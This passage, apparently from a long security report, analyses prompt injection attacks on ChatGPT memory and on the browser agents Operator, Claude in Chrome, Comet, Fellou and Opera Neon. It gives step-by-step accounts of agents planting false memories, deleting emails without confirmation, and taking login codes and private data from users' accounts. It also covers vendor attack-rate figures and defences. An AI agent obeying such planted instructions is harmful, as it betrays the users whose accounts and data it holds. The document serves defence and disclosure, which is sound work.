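OpenAI had fixed only some of the flaws when Tenable published HackedGPT, and Tenable did not specify which, as TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* pointed out. However, Tenable's separate advisory for the automatic prompt lists a fix, while those for search results and planted memories state that OpenAI had not yet deployed one.

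The memory advisory had the same wording in October 2026. This is weak evidence that the flaw remained, because security firms don't always update old advisories, and there seems to be no published retest. Tenable's timeline for that report lists six requests for an update between January and mid-March 2025, none of them answered.

OpenAI's later changes to the link check made it harder for attackers to extract a user's memories, but a planted memory can do harm even if no data reaches the attacker. In the ZombieAgent research, Radware altered a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading health advice.

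OpenAI has also restricted when ChatGPT can use its memory. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it switched memory off entirely to keep attackers from stealing its contents through injections, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). This prevents this theft, but it also means the agent can't draw on the user's earlier chats. In ordinary ChatGPT, OpenAI used a milder rule that kept memory and connected accounts apart, which ZombieAgent bypassed with a shared file. In October 2025, the security firm LayerX reported a way to write to memory by forging a request from the user's browser, without the model having to read anything. Paz (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT Tainted Memories* that this affected ChatGPT users on any browser, though he considered OpenAI's new Atlas browser the most exposed.

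In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had used HTML pop-ups to bypass Lockdown Mode, a stricter security setting in ChatGPT, and had accessed the entire chat history. OpenAI patched the flaw.

False memories also affect AI agents in general. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може запам'ятати брехню* ("ChatGPT can remember a lie") describes GhostWriter, a 2026 study by George Torres, Sharad Shrestha and Satyajayant Misra. Their attack planted false memories in current agents almost 98% of the time, with an average activation rate of about 60%. In one example, an email assistant receives a standing instruction to summarise messages from banks and secretly forward the summaries to the attacker. The researchers considerably reduced the attack's success by checking each memory before the agent saved it and again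 before the agent acted on it.

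## Operator and Claude for Chrome: agents released with published attack rates

Most attacks on ChatGPT got data out through a web address, because the assistant could do little on the web except load images and open pages. An agent that clicks and types can also fill in forms, send messages and delete things. OpenAI offered such an agent, Operator, to paying customers from January 2025, and Anthropic began a trial of Claude for Chrome that August. At release, both companies published their own measurements of how often planted instructions worked.

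### Operator's safeguards

Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, where users could log in to their own accounts. Its model took screenshots of web pages as input and controlled a cursor and keyboard. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes several safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before it made a purchase, sent an email or took any other action with effects outside the browser. On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user was inactive or left the page. Operator refused some tasks, including banking transactions. A separate injection monitor examined the screen and paused the agent if it found what looked like planted instructions.

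The confirmations were mainly meant to catch the model's own mistakes. When OpenAI gave the model 100 typical tasks without safeguards, it made 13 errors. Five were serious or hard to undo, such as an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI described confirmations, refusals and watch mode only as "speed bumps" against attackers.

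OpenAI tested the model on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. With no safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Adding warnings to its instructions reduced this to 47%, and the rate for the finished model was 23%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

The 23% figure is hard to apply to ordinary use. OpenAI chose these attacks because they had worked before, which makes the rate look high. But its developers knew about them while improving the model, so the rate for unfamiliar attacks could be even higher.

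The monitor did better in its own test, where it missed one of 77 injection attempts. It raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% within a day. OpenAI cites this as evidence that it can respond quickly, which is fair, but the 79% is probably a better guide to how the monitor handles attacks OpenAI has not yet seen.

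In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to the newer o3 model. Susceptibility fell from 23% to 20%, or by about one scenario out of 31. The model now asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that needed it, including every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged and called it the primary layer of defence.

### The page that recorded every keystroke

Rehberger paid for a month of Operator and looked for actions it would take without asking for confirmation. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* (February 2025) reports that Operator usually asked before pressing a button such as "Submit" or "Update", but hardly ever before typing.

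Operator's system prompt helps to explain this. Rehberger obtained a copy, and Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes the part about confirmations. The prompt told the model to ask the user before the "final step" of any task with external effects, but not at intermediate steps such as adding goods to a basket. Typing into a form presumably counted as an intermediate step.

However, a website's code can react to each key press before a form is submitted, which is how search boxes suggest words as someone types. Rehberger built a page that sent everything typed into it straight to his server.

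Rehberger planted his instructions in a GitHub issue, a public problem report that strangers can post on most software projects. When he asked Operator to look into the issue, it followed a link to his page, which the issue presented as a useful tool. Operator then opened the user's account settings on Hacker News, a technology forum, and copied the private email address. It went back to Rehberger's page and pasted the address into the text box, which sent it to his server immediately.

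A confirmation before "Submit" would have come too late, because the data had already left. The rule protected against unwanted changes, such as purchases and deletions, but this theft required only reading data on one site and typing it on another. Rehberger used the same method to get a home address and phone number from Booking.com. He noted that some modern sites save changes automatically, so even an unwanted change may not require clicking a final button.

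Operator had another kind of confirmation that was better suited to this attack. When a task crossed from one website to another, it sometimes stopped and, after a pause that could last 20 seconds or more, asked whether to continue. One such message showed Rehberger exactly what was about to happen. Most mentioned only that the websites might contain conflicting instructions, which gives a user little basis for deciding.

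The monitor caught some of his tests. He waited a few days, reworded the instructions and tried again, and the new versions often worked at first. His attempts to make Operator press an "Update" button generally failed, except once early in his research, when it changed his GitHub status without asking. He could not reproduce this.

Rehberger sent OpenAI his demonstrations about three weeks before he published them. They worked quite reliably until about a week before publication, then stopped. OpenAI did not explain what it had changed, so it is unclear whether the fix also blocks other ways of leaking typed text.

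By March 2026, OpenAI was designing its agents on the assumption that some injections would succeed. It compared an agent to a customer service worker who may give refunds only up to a limit set by software. When an injection did succeed, OpenAI relied on the link check to detect when information from the conversation was about to be sent to a third party. For Rehberger's attack, this is a much better test than whether the agent is about to press a button. But OpenAI's examples of what the check covers are searches, bookmarks and page visits, and don't include typing text into a page that is already open.

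### Claude for Chrome and the email about mailbox hygiene

Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, is an extension that works in the user's own browser, so it can use any account the user is already logged in to. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 Max plan subscribers. Anthropic asked for testers without sensitive set-ups and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. It also blocked Claude from some categories of website, including financial services.

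Users could choose which sites Claude visited, and by default Claude asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as buying, publishing or sharing personal data. An experimental "autonomous mode" skipped most of these confirmations. Anthropic ran all its safety tests in that mode, so the results don't include any protection an attentive user would add.

In one test, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was needed. While working through the inbox, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. After Anthropic added new defences, Claude recognised the email as a likely phishing attempt and did not act on it.

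The line about confirmation shows that when a model controls whether to ask for confirmation, an attacker can try to write text that stops it from asking. A check in separate software avoids this problem, as long as the attacker's text cannot influence that software too.

Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. A second set covered four kinds of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields or in the title of a tab. The safeguards reduced the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%, though this is less impressive because Anthropic had worked on defences against these particular attacks.

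Willison (2025) called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such a product should be released without complete protection. Anthropic also wanted the rate much closer to zero before a general release. A trial with 1,000 volunteers who approve risky actions is defensible on those figures, but Willison's description seems fair for a browser that acts alone in someone's email account.

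### Lower rates on harder tests

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on 18 December. With the November release, it published new figures from an automated attacker it had built, which combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against the new Opus 4.5 model with improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk".

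The November test also showed that the measured effect of the August safeguards depended on the attacks used. The safeguards had roughly halved the attack success rate in August, but against the automated attacker in November, they reduced it only from 13.8% to 10.7% on Sonnet 4 and from 8.0% to 7.6% on Opus 4.5.

In 2026 Anthropic released the extension on every paid plan and replaced the test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that no attack in the old test still succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards. The new test uses stronger attacks written by professional red-teamers, people companies hire to attack their products. On this test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, about twelve times the rate published that month.

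Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the new test in more detail. The test has 129 environments, and each attack gets ten attempts. Anthropic selected environments in which the model always sees the attack, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded. The table shows the main figures for browser use, with extended thinking on for the system card's two models.

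| Published | Model | Attacks | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not named | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Professional red-teamers | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Professional red-teamers | 3.70% | 0% |

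These numbers do not form a single trend because the attacks changed twice, and Anthropic changed the grading after its grader model became unavailable. The 2026 system card also reports tests in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, rather than in the 2025 version of the extension. Results within the July 2026 test are comparable, and they show a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

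A more capable model is not always harder to fool. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, but only 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with looser restrictions. No attack in the retired test had succeeded against Fable 5, so that test could no longer reveal a serious weakness.

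The low rates with safeguards come largely from "auto mode", which combines two checks. Probes scan each page for likely injections before the model acts on it, and a classifier compares each proposed action with the user's request. The classifier reviews text before Claude enters it into a page, an action that Operator's confirmations had missed. In 2025, users had to approve risky actions themselves, but Claude in Chrome now uses auto mode to approve actions automatically unless the user turns it off.

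Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. Anthropic's advice to users gives an attack rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 but warns that some risk remains.

Operator's 23% can't be compared with any of these rates, because OpenAI used scenarios that had already fooled its own models. The security firm Gray Swan worked with Anthropic, other AI companies and two government institutes to build a benchmark that allows a fairer comparison, using 1,130 attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. According to Anthropic's system card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison and had an interest in the result, but small differences in set-up wouldn't easily explain such a wide gap.

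### What a 1% success rate means

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the others. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The next table applies the formula to rates Anthropic has published.

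| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

The attempts could be 100 emails to one person or a single comment that 100 people's agents read. With a comment, the attacker may care more about the number of victims, which on average is n × p. If 1,000 people ask their agents to summarise the soup recipe and 1% of the agents obey the comment, about ten people will have beans added to their baskets. This average is correct even if the attempts are not independent.

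### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an attacker has written 100 pages, one of which always fools the agent while the others never do. The average success rate is 1%. If the attacker picks one page at random and uses it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is still 1%, because the other 99 pages fail every time.

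The Opus 5 results show a milder version of this pattern. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, at least one of the ten attempts per environment should have worked in about 40 of the 129 environments. In fact, all the successes came from 11 environments where the model was quite vulnerable.

Other tests show the same gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test with up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives figures for up to 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The table compares the formula's prediction with the measured result.

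| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's later benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, browser, no safeguards | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

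The formula overestimated the risk in every case, but repeated attempts still helped the attacker substantially. In the first Gray Swan test, a model that resisted more than 95% of single attacks failed in most cases when the attacker had 100 tries. With safeguards on, Opus 4.6 failed in 57.1% of cases after 200 attempts, but it resisted all 200 in a coding environment. A rate measured for one kind of work may therefore not apply to another.

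Clustering also makes a result of zero successful attacks less certain. Opus 5 with auto mode resisted all 1,290 attempts in the browser test. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks of this kind would be below about 0.23%, at the 95% confidence level. If the ten attempts in each environment always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 129 independent results, and the limit would be about 2.3%. The appropriate limit is probably between these two figures.

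### Attackers who learn from failure

All these calculations treat an attacker as someone who keeps trying at a fixed level of skill. Rehberger did not work that way with Operator. He noticed that typing rarely triggered a confirmation, designed a page around that fact, and reworded his instructions when the monitor caught them. Each failure made the next attempt more likely to succeed. If the probabilities of success are p₁, p₂ and so on, each given that the earlier attempts failed, the chance of at least one success is

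1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can make later ones much more likely to succeed than the first. The simple formula uses only the first attempt's probability of success, so it may then underestimate the risk.

A model may resist every attack in a fixed test set and still fall for a new one. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 system card that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. Anthropic and OpenAI now also use automated attackers, and OpenAI trained one with reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in Atlas. But Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers still consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems did. Opus 4.5's much higher failure rate against professional red-teamers is consistent with that.

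Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real attacks, since a real attacker does not know exactly how the victim uses the product, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first point is sound, because Rehberger found that his success depended on how the user worded the request. The second is weaker, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own account before approaching a victim. Rehberger needed only a $200 subscription to develop his attack on Operator.

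It is also unclear how far the zero for Opus 5 reflects attackers who could adapt to its defences. Anthropic describes the browser test as adaptive, but doesn't state whether the red-teamers could rework their attacks after auto mode blocked them. Its earlier system cards included results from a bug bounty in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

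## Comet: a Reddit comment that could take over an account

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which published attack rates when they released their browser agents, the AI search company Perplexity gave none when it released its browser, Comet, on 9 July 2025. The *Comet* entry in the AI Agent Index, an academic survey of AI agents, lists no published safety results from Perplexity or outside testers.

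Perplexity's Comet looks like an ordinary browser with an assistant in a sidebar. The assistant can read the open page, search the browsing history and operate websites through the accounts the user is signed in to. Perplexity suggested using it to sort an inbox or keep track of finances. At first only paying customers could get Comet, and Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* notes that Perplexity promised them "enterprise-grade security". Operator and Claude for Chrome usually asked the user before taking a risky action. Once Comet had started, it carried on without asking, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which gave it the highest autonomy rating in the survey.

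### The audit before launch

Perplexity hired an outside firm, Trail of Bits, in April 2025 to attack Comet before its release. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the work, but Trail of Bits did not publish it until February 2026, so Comet's first users could not have known what the testers had found.

Trail of Bits began by mapping how private data could leave the browser. It treated the user's computer, which holds the cookies and browsing data, as one zone, and Perplexity's servers, which run the chats, as another. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history connect the two zones. An attacker who steered those tools could read private pages and send their contents elsewhere.

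The testers found four ways to steer Comet. In the first, the page contained instructions for summarising it, which Comet often followed because the user had asked for a summary. In the second, the theft was disguised as a security measure, such as a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots. The third used a fake message from Comet's maker and the fourth a fake message from the user, much as Greshake had imitated Bing's private reasoning in 2023.

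Trail of Bits combined these techniques into five working attacks. In each, the user asked Comet to summarize a page the testers controlled, and Comet sent the user's Gmail messages to the testers' server. In most, Comet tried to open what appeared to be another page on the testers' site, and that address redirected it to Gmail. Comet then copied the mailbox as if it were the missing part of the page. A filter that searched the original page for suspicious destinations might have found only the testers' own site.

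In the attack that imitated the user, a false message on the first page sent the agent to a second page and gave it permission to share personal data with the testers' site. Instructions on the second page then relied on that permission.

One attack worked only when its false system warning contained three accidental misspellings. When the testers corrected them, Comet identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits was surprised by this and did not explain it. A single blocked attack therefore proves little, because a nearly identical version may succeed.

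Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the post that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits does not report retesting the attacks after Perplexity's changes and refers readers to Perplexity's own publications for the fixes, so the claim rests on Perplexity's word.

### From a hidden comment to a login code

Sixteen days after Comet's launch, Artem Chaikin of Brave found another way to get from a web page into a user's Gmail. Brave was comparing existing agents with the one it was building for its assistant, Leo. The attack that Chaikin and Sahib describe didn't require the attacker to own the page.

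The attack targeted the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity lets people log in with an email address and a one-time code that it sends to that address, so anyone who has both can log in as the user. The attack obtained both as follows.

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit and puts the instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers the text until a reader clicks on it.
2. The user opens the page in Comet and presses the button that summarises it. Comet passes part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. The user does nothing further.
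3. The agent opens the user's account page on Perplexity's website and reads the email address there.
4. The agent opens Perplexity's login page at a slightly altered address and enters the email address. Perplexity emails a login code.
5. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the code.
6. The agent replies to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code. The attacker reads the reply and logs in.

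The altered address in step 4 had an extra full stop after "perplexity.ai". Both versions lead to Perplexity, but a browser treats them as different domains and, to keep sites apart, does not share login cookies between them. At the usual address, Perplexity would have recognised the user and would have had no reason to send a code. At the altered address, the user appeared not to be logged in.

The attack worked only if the user was signed in to Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit, which is not unusual. The attacker also had to use the code before it expired, though a simple program could watch the thread for a reply. The attacker did not need a server to receive the data, because Reddit published it. OpenAI's link check would not have stopped this step, since it examines web addresses and the stolen data was in the text of a comment.

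Chaikin and Sahib warn that the same method could expose bank accounts and company systems. The title of a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, *Comet AI browser can get prompt injected from any site*, adds that this could drain the reader's bank account. Brave demonstrated none of these attacks. But many other services send login codes or password resets by email, so an agent that can read the mailbox could probably help an attacker get into some of those accounts.

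### Why the same-origin policy did not help

In Brave's attack, the browser opened Gmail in the normal way, Comet gave the page's text to the model, and the agent typed part of it into Reddit. The same-origin policy allows each of these actions. It would have stopped a script on Reddit from reading Gmail, because the two sites have different host names, but the attack didn't use such a script.

Wang and colleagues compare this kind of attack with cross-site scripting, an older way around the policy. In cross-site scripting, the attacker plants code in the site that holds the private data, and the browser runs it with that site's permissions. Stealing a login code from Gmail this way would require finding a flaw in Gmail. Brave's attack needed no flaw in Gmail or Reddit, because the attacker only had to put text on the page where the data would end up.

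Chaikin and Sahib add that cross-origin resource sharing, which lets a website specify which other sites' scripts may read its data, was equally useless. Even if Gmail blocked every other site, the agent could still read the user's email because it was using the user's own session.

Google's Chrome team reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that a compromised agent with access to any site can in effect bypass Site Isolation, the Chrome feature that runs different websites in separate processes.

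Wang and colleagues built their proposed approval step into a program called SOPGuard. It labels each piece of data with its origin, and the label stays with any text the model writes from that data. In Brave's attack, SOPGuard should interrupt the agent when it pastes the Gmail code into Reddit. It might do so earlier, at step 4, because the email address came from "perplexity.ai" and the agent entered it on the version of the site with the extra full stop, which has a different host name. When the researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, it eliminated all the violations in their benchmark and increased running time by 2% to 6%.

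### A patch that seemed to hold

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave found the flaw and reported it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged the report and put a first fix in place |
| 28 July | Brave retested Comet and found the fix incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave gave Perplexity one week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's last test before publication suggested that the flaw was patched |
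| 20 August | Brave published the attack |
| By 25 August | Brave reported that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack |

Perplexity reacted quickly, but neither company explained what the fixes changed. Brave's decision to publish was reasonable, since its latest test had found no remaining problem. But some form of the attack still worked, so publishing the method put Comet's users at risk. Brave added a note about this to its post and reported the problem to Perplexity again. It did not publish the variant or say how far the attack got.

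Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communications, said "This vulnerability is fixed". He pointed to the company's bug bounty programme and said the company had worked directly with Brave on the repair. SQ Magazine's *Comet browser security flaw exposed user data* adds that Perplexity confirmed the patch to the technology site CNET. Brave first reported the flaw on 25 July. The magazine gives the date as 11 August, which is when Brave announced its plan to publish. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* also quotes Dwyer's statement and notes that Perplexity did not publish a security roadmap.

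Dwyer and Brave may both have been right. Dwyer was talking about the vulnerability that Brave had disclosed, which Brave thought was patched on 13 August, while Brave's later note was about that kind of attack in general. Perplexity's fix had apparently stopped the attack Brave demonstrated, but not every variant. A customer who read only Dwyer's statement would probably have thought the fix covered more than it did.

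### Separating the user's words from the page's

Chaikin and Sahib proposed that browsers separate the user's instructions from page content, check whether the agent's actions match the user's request, ask the user before sensitive actions, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing.

Willison objected to Brave's first recommendation, which originally said that the browser should separate the user's instructions from the page's text when it sends them to the model. He replied that the model still receives both in one stream of tokens, and that after nearly three years of attempts nobody had found a convincing way to make it tell them apart. This is a strong objection to relying on labels around the page's text, and Trail of Bits' imitation messages had already shown how Comet could mistake one kind of text for another.

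Brave's post now recommends separating the two texts when the browser sends them to the "backend", the company's servers, and says that a model's output may be unsafe once it has received both. In this form, the proposal is compatible with Willison's objection. Labels on the server are still useful because ordinary software can use them, for example to keep the page's text away from a second model that checks the first.

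A model may also recognise an injection and obey it anyway. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models both as detectors of injections and as agents carrying out a user's task. Some identified an injection when asked to look for one, then followed the same injection during the task. This suggests that better labels alone would not be enough to stop these attacks. The researchers, who include Polley, work at Perplexity or have ties to it, so the company had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

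Willison prefers CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request and plans the steps, while the other reads untrusted text and cannot use any tools. If the user asks for a summary of a Reddit page, the plan is to read the page and show a summary. A comment could distort the summary but could not add a visit to Gmail to the plan. Sahib confirmed on Hacker News that Brave knew of CaMeL.

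*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than simpler defences, including Microsoft's Spotlighting, on a standard set of tests for AI agents, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. Web browsing is difficult for CaMeL because an agent often cannot know its next step until it has seen the page. For example, an agent asked for the cheapest flight has to react to the flights it finds.

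### Checking actions and asking the user

Brave's second safeguard compares the model's proposed actions with the user's request. It does not require the model to separate instructions from data, and is meant to work even if the model has already followed an attacker's instructions. In the Reddit attack, the mismatch was obvious because summarising a discussion thread does not require opening Gmail.

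The check's reliability depends on what performs it. Brave released an early version of its own agent in December 2025, with a second model that receives the user's request and the first model's answer, but not the web page. Brave admits that a page could still make the first model write an answer that misleads the second. Tenable had used much the same method to pass instructions from SearchGPT to ChatGPT. Google's checker for Chrome receives only a description of the proposed action, according to Parker, which gives an attacker less opportunity to manipulate it.

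A check of this kind also misses harmful actions that match the user's request. Tom's Hardware describes a test by the security firm Guardio in which Comet bought an Apple Watch from a fake shop. If the user has asked for a watch, the purchase is consistent with the request.

On Hacker News, critics objected that such checks only reduce the odds of a successful attack. One argued that calculating odds makes little sense when an attacker chooses the input. Sahib replied that Brave considered the measures "necessary, not sufficient", and that stopping 90% of easy attacks was worthwhile if a browser had other defences too. He is right that a partial defence can be useful, but the critics are right that odds mean little against a determined attacker. Chen and colleagues took injections that worked in only a few percent of tasks and had a program revise them after each failure. Against one agent,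 the revised versions succeeded 95.41% of the time.

The third safeguard, asking the user before a sensitive action, would have stopped Brave's demonstration if the browser had asked before posting the reply. The attacker could not see the reply until the agent posted it, so the question would have come in time, unlike Operator's confirmations in Rehberger's keystroke attack. The attacks in the April audit would have been harder to catch because at least one sent the emails as part of a web address, and few browsers would ask permission to open a page. Google closes this gap in Chrome with a rule like OpenAI's. The agent can open an address the model has written only if that address is already publicly known.

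Ordinary software can enforce a confirmation requirement more reliably than a model can. Brave says in its post that "the model" should require the user's involvement, but a model that has accepted a stranger's instructions may also skip confirmation if told it is unnecessary, as Claude did with the email about mailbox hygiene. Brave's browser does not ask users to approve each site the agent visits because Brave, like OpenAI with its link check, wanted to avoid training them to ignore warnings.

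### Keeping the agent out of the user's accounts

Of the four safeguards, isolation holds up best against Willison's objection, because it still works if the model treats the comment as genuine instructions. Sahib called it the most important of the four. Brave asks in its post whether a browser really needs access to a user's email to summarise Reddit discussions, and a commenter on Hacker News asked much the same about Comet.

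Brave's own agent runs only after the user starts it, in a separate browser profile with its own cookies. If it obeyed the Reddit comment and opened Gmail, it would find a login page. But someone who wants help with their email has to sign in on that profile, and an injection could then reach the mailbox. Sahib acknowledged that the hard part was isolating the agent without losing the uses people want it for.

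Google chose a compromise that lets the agent use the accounts in the user's normal browser but limits which sites it can reach during a task. A separate component, which does not see page content, picks the relevant sites and divides them into a list the agent can only read and a list where it can also click and type. For a summary of a Reddit thread, Gmail should be on neither list. Parker wrote that the first version used a simpler, single list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Under that version, the agent could still carry data between Gmail and Reddit if a task involved both.

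Brave was developing a competitor to Comet, so it had something to gain from showing that Comet was unsafe. There is little reason to doubt the finding, because Brave showed the attack on video and Perplexity said the two companies had worked together to fix it. Brave's commercial interest is easier to see in its advice, because all four proposals assume that companies will keep building these browsers, despite Willison's doubts and the view of some people on Hacker News that the feature should not exist. Brave did describe its own agent as "inherently dangerous" and keep it switched off by default. The agent was still an optional test feature in May 2026, when Brave extended it from its development version to all versions of the browser.

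### A second flaw after a paid audit

In both the April attacks and the Reddit attack, the user asked for a summary, text on the page took control of the agent, and the agent opened Gmail and passed on what it found. Polley's statement that Perplexity closed the gaps before launch can therefore be true only of the five attacks from the audit. Perplexity may well have blocked those, but a web page could still send the agent into the user's mailbox.

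Trail of Bits identified the right weakness three months before Brave did, and no audit can try every possible wording, so Brave's later finding doesn't mean the audit was poor. Nobody has published a test of the April attacks on the version released in July, so the finding doesn't prove that Perplexity ignored the audit's results either. The two findings also can't show whether Comet was less safe than its rivals. Trail of Bits wrote that any agent with access to a user's accounts faced similar attacks.

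They show that Perplexity's changes before launch left this route of attack open. Trail of Bits recommends, among other things, that companies give an agent only the permissions it needs, which is close to Brave's argument for isolation. A summary button that could not open other websites would have stopped the Reddit attack and all five attacks from the audit, whatever the planted text said. Perplexity later applied this principle to files on the user's computer. After the security firm Zenity used a calendar invitation to make Comet read such files, Perplexity blocked access to them in the browser's code, according to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*.

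## Screenshots, links and visible text: Comet, Fellou and Opera Neon

In Brave's Reddit attack, Comet took instructions from the text of a web page. Between August and November 2025, researchers reported that it also took instructions from a fake CAPTCHA, a link, a screenshot and a calendar invitation. Brave found similar flaws in two other agentic browsers, Fellou and Opera Neon.

| Product and source of the instructions | Found by | Reported | Published | Indirect injection? | Fix |
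|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet: hidden text beside a fake CAPTCHA | Guardio | Not stated | August 2025 | Yes | None reported |
| Fellou: visible page text | Brave | 20 August 2025 | 21 October 2025 | Yes | None reported |
| Comet: a link | LayerX | 27 August 2025 | 4 October 2025 | No | None reported; Perplexity rejected the report |
| Comet: faint text in a screenshot | Brave | 1 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 | Yes | None reported |
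| Opera Neon: transparent page text | Brave | 14 October 2025 | 23 October 2025 | Yes | Brave confirmed it |
| Comet: calendar invitation (local files) | Zenity | 22 October 2025 | 3 March 2026 | Yes | Zenity confirmed the second patch, then got round it |
| Comet: calendar invitation (password vault) | Zenity | 3 November 2025 | 3 March 2026 | Yes | Partly optional settings |

### Faint text in a screenshot

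Comet users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe hiding instructions in an image as faint light blue text on a yellow background. A person would probably not notice the text. When the user took a screenshot and asked a question, Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model without separating them from the question. The model then used the browser's tools as the attacker wanted. Brave could not tell exactly how Comet read the text, because Comet's code is not public.

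These instructions existed only as coloured pixels, so deleting or scanning hidden text in the page's HTML would not have caught them. But the attack worked only if the user took a screenshot of the right part of the page, which people do less often than they ask for a summary. Brave described the harm only in general terms and gave no success rate.

Brave reported the flaw on 1 October, told Perplexity the next day that it planned to publish, and did so on 21 October. Brave's timeline lists no reply or fix. There seems to be no published retest, so it is unclear how long the attack kept working.

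### Visible text in Fellou

In the same post, Brave reported that Fellou resisted some attacks that used hidden text but followed instructions in a page's visible text. Telling Fellou to open a page was enough to trigger the attack, even without asking for a summary, because the browser sent the page's text to its model along with the user's request.

In the soup example, the user would only have to say "open the soup recipe", and a comment in ordinary black text could send the agent to the supermarket's site. The user might notice the comment, but the agent could already be acting on it. Users could not have protected themselves by avoiding summaries of unfamiliar pages.

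Brave reported this flaw on 20 August, the day it published the Reddit attack, and made the flaw public two months later. It recorded no reply or fix from Fellou.

### Opera's accidental rejection and quick repair

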